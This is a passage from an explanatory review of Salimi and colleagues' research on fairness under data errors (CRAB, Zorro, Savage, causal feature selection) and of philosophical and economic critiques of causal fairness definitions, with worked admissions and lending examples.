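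Karlaš and colleagues therefore treat an error as uncertainty about which repair is right. If someone's income is missing, filling in an average hides that the true figure could be much higher or lower. The alternative is to consider every version of the dataset consistent with what is known about its errors, called the possible worlds, and check which conclusions hold in all of them. Database researchers have long handled queries on inconsistent data this way, and Salimi and his collaborators apply the idea to trained models.

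### A range of fairness values under selection bias

Selection bias is hard to repair because the missing information is about people who never entered the data. Police records, for example, cover only people the police dealt with, so a model that is fair on those records can still be unfair in the whole population. In *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling*, Zhu, Sabri and colleagues (2022) introduced CRAB, a system that calculates how unfair a model could be in the population and trains models to keep that figure low.

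The user has to know which factors influenced selection into the data, but not how strongly. In a causal graph, a variable C indicates whether a person entered the data, and arrows run into C from the factors that influenced selection, called U. Among people with the same protected attribute, the same admissible attributes and the same U, selection is unrelated to anything else about them. The model's rate of favourable predictions in each such group is therefore the same in the data as in the population. The size of each group in the population is unknown.

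Suppose a bank has records only for people who visited a branch, and that the chance of a visit depended only on sex and area. The bank may not have the information in the census column below.

| Group | Approved in North | Approved in South | Share in North, bank's records | Share in North, census | Approved overall, records | Approved overall, population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 50% | 25% | 80% | 55% | 66% |
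| Women | 60% | 40% | 75% | 30% | 55% | 46% |

In the bank's records, the model approves men and women at the same rate. Without the census, all the bank can infer is that the population rate lies between 50% and 70% for men and between 40% and 60% for women. The gap could be anything from 10 points in women's favour to 30 in men's. CRAB works with the worst case, which is the highest rate for the favoured group minus the lowest rate for the other:

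max over u of P(favourable | S = 1, U = u) − min over u of P(favourable | S = 0, U = u).

If there are admissible attributes, CRAB repeats the calculation for each combination of their values and averages the results. With the census shares, the range shrinks to a single value, a gap of 20 points in men's favour. Partial information about the population also narrows the range.

To train a fair model, CRAB adds a penalty for this upper bound to the usual loss. A model whose worst-case gap is zero in both directions is fair in every possible world. In the bank example, a zero gap would require the same approval rate for men and women in both areas, even if area were a good predictor of repayment. When little is known about the population, guaranteeing fairness can therefore make the model less accurate.

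The experiments measured fairness by demographic parity and equality of opportunity, which compares the groups' rates of favourable predictions among people whose true outcome is favourable. Both measures are associational, and the causal graph describes how the data were collected, so Salimi's own objection that comparing rates can misidentify discrimination still applies to CRAB's guarantees.

Zhu, Sabri and colleagues also proved that selection can make a model unfair when complete data would have produced a fair one only if selection depends on the outcome and also on the protected attribute or something associated with it. They tested five selection procedures on synthetic data and measured accuracy with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Four procedures left unfairness at 0.017 or less and F1 at 0.957. The one that met both conditions raised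 unfairness to 0.235 and lowered F1 to 0.850. Most earlier corrections for selection bias don't cover this case because they assume that selection doesn't depend on the outcome once the other attributes are known.

The main experiments used the Adult data, law students' exam results and 3.2 million mortgage applications. Salimi and his colleagues introduced selection bias into the training data but not the test data. At its strictest setting, and with no information about the population, CRAB kept unfairness below 0.05 on all three datasets. F1 fell by about 8% on Adult and by less than 1% on the others. Most of the standard fairness methods left substantial unfairness in most cases. Outside information reduced CRAB's loss in F1. On Adult, with demographic parity as the fairness measure, partial population data raised its F1 from 0.52 to 0.59.

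Zhu, Sabri and colleagues call the strictest results "perfect fairness", which is too strong. With a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, CRAB only got unfairness below 0.12, although the rival methods all exceeded 0.17. This may be partly because CRAB trains on predicted probabilities instead of final decisions, and because its bound ignores sampling error. A more serious limit is that the researchers created the selection bias themselves, so they knew what it depended on. A bank that overlooked one of the influences could calculate a range that excludes the true value. A bank would also need records of both men and women from every area.

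### Zorro: training on every possible world

CRAB deals with people missing from the data, while Zorro deals with missing or inaccurate values. In *Learning from Uncertain Data*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed Zorro to find every linear model that training could have produced, given the values the data might really have. Training on each possible version of the data separately is infeasible, because even a table with 20 uncertain values, each with ten possibilities, has 10²⁰ versions.

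Zorro does the calculation once, with symbols in place of the uncertain values. If a car weighs between 2,900 and 3,100 pounds, Zorro writes its weight as 3,000 + 100e, where e can be any number from −1 to 1. Each uncertain value has its own symbol, and the set of points that such expressions can describe is called a zonotope. Because quantities that vary together share symbols, subtracting the car's weight from itself gives 0, whereas subtracting the interval from itself gives anything from −200 to 200.

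The learning method is gradient descent, which improves a model's coefficients in small steps. Each step multiplies symbols, and the expressions soon become too long to handle. Zorro replaces the products with new symbols that cover at least the same range, which keeps the expressions short but makes them less precise. The imprecision can grow at every step until the result is useless.

Zhu and colleagues solve this by splitting the coefficients into ordinary numbers, terms that use the data's own symbols, and terms that use the new ones. They then solve for coefficients whose range would stay the same after another step. They prove that the result includes the best model for every possible version of the data, though it may also include models that no version would produce. A narrow range of predictions is therefore reliable, but a wide one may overstate the uncertainty.

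Salimi and his colleagues tested Zorro on predictions of fuel consumption for 392 cars and medical charges for 1,338 insured people. They counted a prediction as robust if its possible range was narrow enough, which for cars meant within 5% of the range of fuel consumption in the data. When only the training labels were uncertain, an earlier interval-based method failed to certify most predictions as robust at the higher levels of uncertainty, while Zorro certified all of them. Zorro certified fewer predictions when the cars' weights were uncertain.

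In another experiment relevant to the tutorial's warning about false assurance, Zhu and colleagues removed values from a dataset and used a regression coefficient to estimate the effect of a treatment. When they filled each gap using similar records, the estimate sometimes had the wrong sign. Zorro instead gave a range guaranteed to contain the coefficient from the complete data, provided the true values were among the possibilities considered.

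Zorro works only for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, and its ranges become looser as the data become more uncertain. Extending it to other kinds of model would require new techniques for each. The paper presents fairness as one use of the approach, but its experiments measure only predictions, losses and coefficients.

### Searching for damaging errors

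Most working pipelines are too complicated for Zorro's algebra. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) introduces Savage, a system that searches for the realistic errors that would do the most harm. Savage automates the choice of errors, which Islam and colleagues made by hand when they tested fairness methods on damaged COMPAS records.

Errors in real data tend to follow patterns. For example, people with low incomes may be more likely to leave the income question blank, and a blank answer may make a mistake elsewhere in the record more likely. Savage represents such patterns with a graph of what each error depends on and templates for missing values, wrong labels and selection bias. It searches for the most harmful pattern of dependence and, within each pattern, for the specific corruption that most reduces the model's performance.

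Savage treats the pipeline as a black box, so it can test data preparation and training together and needs no gradients. Running a large pipeline thousands of times would be slow, so Savage can search on a faster substitute and then apply the harmful patterns it finds to the real pipeline. This made Savage more than ten times faster on datasets with millions of rows. The experiments revealed serious weaknesses in leading pipelines that earlier tests had missed.

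Savage is more general than Zorro but lacks its guarantee. Savage can show that a plausible set of errors breaks a pipeline, but a search that finds none doesn't prove the pipeline safe. A pattern that harms the substitute may not harm the real pipeline as much, and the search covers only errors that the templates can describe.

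## How researchers have used, extended and criticised the approach

The clearest signs of uptake come from database research. A UC San Diego speaker biography lists a best paper award at SIGMOD 2019, where Salimi and his co-authors presented Capuchin, and a research highlight award from the same conference a year later. An online index of four database conferences lists 37 papers that cite the Capuchin paper, at least five of them co-written by Salimi. Another, on a system called PreFair, uses Capuchin's definition of fairness and has the phrase "justifiably fair synthetic data" in its title. In 2024 SIGMOD also hosted GUIDE-AI, a workshop on governing and integrating data for responsible AI.

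Several of Salimi's collaborators began as his trainees. Romila Pradhan, first author on the Gopher paper, was his postdoctoral researcher in 2020 and 2021 before she became an assistant professor at Purdue. Jiongli Zhu, first author on the CRAB and Zorro papers, joined him as a master's student and stayed for a doctorate. Baharan Khatami, another doctoral student, works on causal inference and fairness.

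Zhu and Khatami also connect the group to FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Both helped to judge submissions as members of its program committee in 2023 and 2024, but this doesn't show that Salimi's work influenced the papers FAccT published. Two critiques of causal fairness from the 2020 and 2021 conferences, discussed below, don't cite him, though two papers are too few to measure his influence.

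### Choosing columns instead of repairing rows

In *Interventional Fairness*, Salimi and his co-authors objected that training only on admissible attributes makes a classifier less accurate. *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to recover some of that accuracy without changing any records. The method searches for additional columns that a classifier can use without picking up forbidden influence. Sainyam Galhotra also co-wrote the LEWIS paper with Salimi, so the extension is not wholly independent.

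The method's first stage keeps any column that is independent of the protected attribute, either unconditionally or given some of the admissible attributes. The second keeps any remaining column that adds no information about the label given the admissible attributes and the columns already chosen. Columns from the second stage may reveal the protected attribute, such as a person's sex. A perfectly trained classifier would gain nothing from using them, but a real one might still use them, so the guarantee for these columns is weaker.

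This method would handle the second invented college better than Capuchin or OTClean, both of which would alter its records even though its admissions are fair. Half the applicants of each sex are qualified, so qualifications are independent of sex and pass the first stage. A classifier could then learn to admit exactly the qualified applicants.

A faster version tests columns in batches and splits a batch only when it fails the test. If 1,000 columns are all harmless, a single test can be enough to show it. Running fewer tests also leads to fewer false results by chance.

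Both versions assume that any independence in the data reflects the causal graph, which isn't always true. Suppose two yes-or-no columns match for every woman and differ for every man. Each column alone can be unrelated to sex, but together they reveal it completely. The batch containing both would fail the test, but each column would then pass on its own, so the classifier would receive both.

Galhotra and colleagues report fairer classifiers than Capuchin's, without much loss of accuracy, in tests on medical, credit, COMPAS and Adult data. One of their measures was the gap in error rates between groups. This associational measure counts influence through admissible attributes, which both methods permit. On COMPAS, they found that an admissible attribute's correlation with race affected the result. Part of the comparison therefore tests Capuchin against a goal it was not designed to meet.

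### Purpose, law and use

*Responsible Data Management*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* by Julia Stoyanovich, Capuchin co-author Bill Howe and others, discusses automated decision systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It treats the repair of training data as one part of a much larger task. The article distinguishes bias that already exists in society from bias that a system's technical design introduces and bias that emerges when people use the system. It presents Capuchin as a way to reduce the first kind.

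Stoyanovich and her co-authors compare data to a mirror. Someone who sees only a distorted reflection can't tell whether the mirror or the world is warped. This agrees with Salimi's argument that identifying discrimination from a table of observations requires outside assumptions. They add that people, not data or algorithms, have to decide whether the world is as it should be.

The article's summary of Capuchin misstates a theorem. In the original, a process is justifiably fair if the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about the outcome, contains only admissible attributes. The article instead lets this set contain anything in the Markov boundary of the admissible attributes. Under the article's version, a college that admitted people by hobby alone could count as justifiably fair, as long as hobbies also influenced their choice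 of department.

The article's larger contribution is to raise questions that repairing the data does not answer, such as whether a decision should be automated at all and whether the system works. A résumé screener trained on repaired data could treat men and women alike and still be useless at finding good employees.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request the erasure of their personal data, and Stoyanovich and colleagues argue that a deletion must carry through to everything derived from the record. Repairing a dataset makes this harder. In the earlier example of chess players and rowers, the repaired group had as many admissions as rejections for each hobby. If one admitted chess player asks for erasure, hobby predicts admission again and someone has to redo the repair.

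Problems can also appear after deployment. In a ranked list, one of two equally suitable candidates has to come first, and hiring managers will pay that candidate more attention. If managers trust a system that favours one kind of applicant, their hiring decisions can become the training data for the next version. Salimi's methods can repair that data, but they don't monitor the managers. The article concludes that accountability always rests with a person.

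### Whether anyone can intervene on sex or race

Justifiable fairness compares the results of do(S = 0) and do(S = 1), so those expressions have to mean something when S is sex or race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that they usually don't. They criticise causal graphs in fairness research generally and don't name Salimi, but their main example is also the Berkeley case. They consider sending every applicant to the mathematics department, then comparing admissions when everyone's sex is set to male with admissions when it is set to female. This is the calculation K-fairness requires when K is the department.

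Such calculations assume modularity, which means that changing one arrow in the graph leaves the others unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to illustrate the problem with this assumption. If a graph shows being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass, modularity implies that every Catholic could attend a Saturday service at a temple instead, while "Catholic" kept its meaning and all its other effects. But Mass is part of Catholicism rather than an effect of it.

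They argue that sex works similarly. Part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that people associate mathematics with men and that more men apply to study it. An intervention that sent everyone to the mathematics department would change what sex means, so researchers might learn little from it about discrimination in the world as it is.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also ask why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but this is not the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If sex were only a physical trait, rejecting women would be no different. They conclude that the supposed indirect effects of sex are what make its direct effect objectionable, and that a method that separates the two fails to capture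 why sex discrimination is wrong.

This argument is most convincing when the intervention would change a whole society. Salimi could ask a narrower question about how one college would treat one more applicant. Sending a single applicant to the mathematics department would leave mathematics as male-dominated as before. A researcher could also change the sex on one form. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, note that researchers can sometimes study a change in how a decision-maker perceives someone, for instance by altering the name on a job application.

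However, the narrower question covers only the direct influence of sex, while Capuchin also blocks its influence through inadmissible attributes such as hobbies. The objection still applies to this indirect influence, because editing a woman's form cannot show which hobbies she would have had as a man, with a different childhood.

A second defence is that Capuchin only enforces an independence condition, which anyone can check in the table, and never intervenes on people. A user who rejects causal claims about sex might still want this. But without those claims, the condition is only a comparison of rates within groups. Salimi used the two invented colleges to show that such comparisons can't identify discrimination, so this defence gives up the main argument for using Capuchin.

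In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Smart focus on statements about individuals, such as "if Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan". They mainly criticise counterfactual fairness, a definition by Kusner and colleagues that requires a person to get the same decision they would have got if they had belonged to another group. They extend the criticism to one other causal method and don't name Salimi.

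They ask which theory of race could make the statement about Nora meaningful. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If history and social power created race, then it arguably can't vary separately from them. The remaining option is that race is a biological trait, which they consider scientifically outdated. The argument about social power is the weakest, because someone can believe that society created race and still believe that lenders react to it. They also argue that the truth of the statement depends on which imagined version of Nora is most similar to the real one, and that there is no neutral way to rank the versions.

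Capuchin mostly avoids this second problem because it compares groups, and Salimi and colleagues warn that data can't show what would have happened to a particular person. LEWIS is more open to it. Its necessity score for race would be the chance that an approved applicant would have been rejected if they were of another race, the kind of claim Kasirzadeh and Smart question. Its recommendations are less open to the objection because they concern things a person can change, such as savings. Kasirzadeh and Smart list ten sets of questions for designers to answer before using counterfactuals, including what a variable called "race" leaves out. A LEWIS user could publish the answers along with the scores.

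Causal definitions remain popular despite these objections. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), a survey, says the need for causality in fairness research is "now widely accepted". *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary that discusses educational and psychological testing, still recommends asking how someone would have performed as a member of another group. Its example is socioeconomic status, which is easier to imagine changing than race because a policy can raise a family's income.

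### Who decides what is admissible

The second criticism arises from Capuchin's experiments. For COMPAS, Salimi and his colleagues treated prior convictions as admissible while acknowledging that race might influence these convictions. They explained that this was common in the literature, but that doesn't justify the choice.

The choice of which variables are admissible can determine whether a rule counts as fair. Suppose 20% of people in each of two racial groups commit an offence, but the police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, so half of its offenders are convicted, compared with a quarter of the other group's. A rule that flags everyone with a conviction will flag 10% of the first group and 5% of the second, even though both offend at the same rate. The rule is justifiably fair if convictions are admissible and unfair if they aren't.

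Salimi and colleagues reply that "only users can identify this classification", so the user must supply the list of admissible attributes. This is a good answer to anyone who expects an algorithm to settle a moral question. Associational definitions also involve moral choices, and Capuchin at least requires the user to write the choice down where others can dispute it. *Responsible Data Management* mentions Salimi's method with approval and similarly argues that whether a gap in mathematics scores between racial groups counts as bias depends on whether one believes the scores reflect ability or access to tutoring.

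The reply doesn't say which users should choose the admissible attributes. A court or a bank that runs Capuchin would be setting the standard for its own decisions, and could meet it by listing enough attributes as admissible. Salimi's own collaborators have made different choices about which attributes are admissible, since the OTClean experiments treated prior convictions as inadmissible.

The list is also crude. It can't express every moral view, because it treats each attribute as either admissible or not. Convictions, for example, reflect both conduct and policing, and a user might want to permit only the influence of conduct. Path-specific definitions of fairness can make such distinctions by permitting some routes through the causal graph and forbidding others. Salimi and his colleagues considered this approach but rejected it as often impractical, because estimating the influence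 along a single route requires very strong assumptions.

### Whether causal fairness makes the results worse

Nilforoshan and colleagues ask what happens when an institution follows a causal definition of fairness. They study a college with a limited number of places, whose decision-makers all want more graduates and either want more diversity or are indifferent to it. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy, within the same limit on places, that all these decision-makers would prefer.

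"Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences" examines five causal definitions of fairness. For three of them, it proves that in almost every possible population, any policy that meets the definition is strongly Pareto dominated. One of these three, path-specific fairness, includes the fourth definition, Kusner's counterfactual fairness, as a special case. The general theorem does not cover the fifth definition, which still fails in some common situations.

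In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, race affects educational opportunity, which affects both preparation for college and test scores. The college sees only race and test scores, and the rule forbids race from influencing admission through the effect of opportunity on scores. The best policy that satisfies the rule is a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance, regardless of preparation.

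The proof starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission. The rule requires their chance to equal the average chance they would have had in the other racial group, across all the scores they might have received there. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does. If these applicants could have received any score in the other group, everyone in that group must have the same high chance. The rule then gives the remaining applicants that chance too.

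These theorems don't cover justifiable fairness. Nilforoshan and colleagues cite the feature selection paper by Galhotra and colleagues, but they don't name Salimi, and his definition isn't among the five they consider. The closest of these is path-specific fairness, which concerns what would have happened to applicants with particular characteristics, whereas justifiable fairness compares populations under interventions. The general theorem also requires the value of admitting an applicant to vary continuously, while Capuchin works only with discrete data. The lottery theorem allows discrete data but applies only to path-specific rules.

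Capuchin's repairs can nevertheless cause the same kind of loss. The second invented college admits all 100 of its qualified applicants. After Capuchin's simplest repair, with department as the only admissible attribute, women would get about 60 of the 100 places, but only about 60 of the students admitted would be qualified. The college could instead admit all 50 qualified women, 11 other women and 39 qualified men. That would give it more qualified students (89) and more women (61).

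In this case, the loss comes from the stricter condition that Capuchin enforces, not from the definition of justifiable fairness. The college's original policy already met that definition, and no policy could admit more qualified people. But the example depends on men and women being equally qualified. If sex influenced qualifications, the original policy would be justifiably fair only if the user marked qualifications as admissible.

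Justifiable fairness limits how a college can pursue diversity. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that the undominated policies in their setting rank applicants within each group and can set a different cut-off for each group. Justifiable fairness rules out different cut-offs because it forbids any effect of sex once all the other attributes are fixed, so a college could not use sex directly even to admit more women.

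The theorems compare policies by the preferences of decision-makers, not applicants, so they do not show that causal fairness leaves everyone worse off. A weak applicant might well prefer the lottery. The theorems also leave out decision-makers who value equal treatment for its own sake and would accept fewer graduates to get it. The results do not favour associational definitions either, since Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar theorem for ordinary equalized odds. They suggest choosing policies by their expected consequences, which would still require causal inference to predict them and some agreement about how much each matters.
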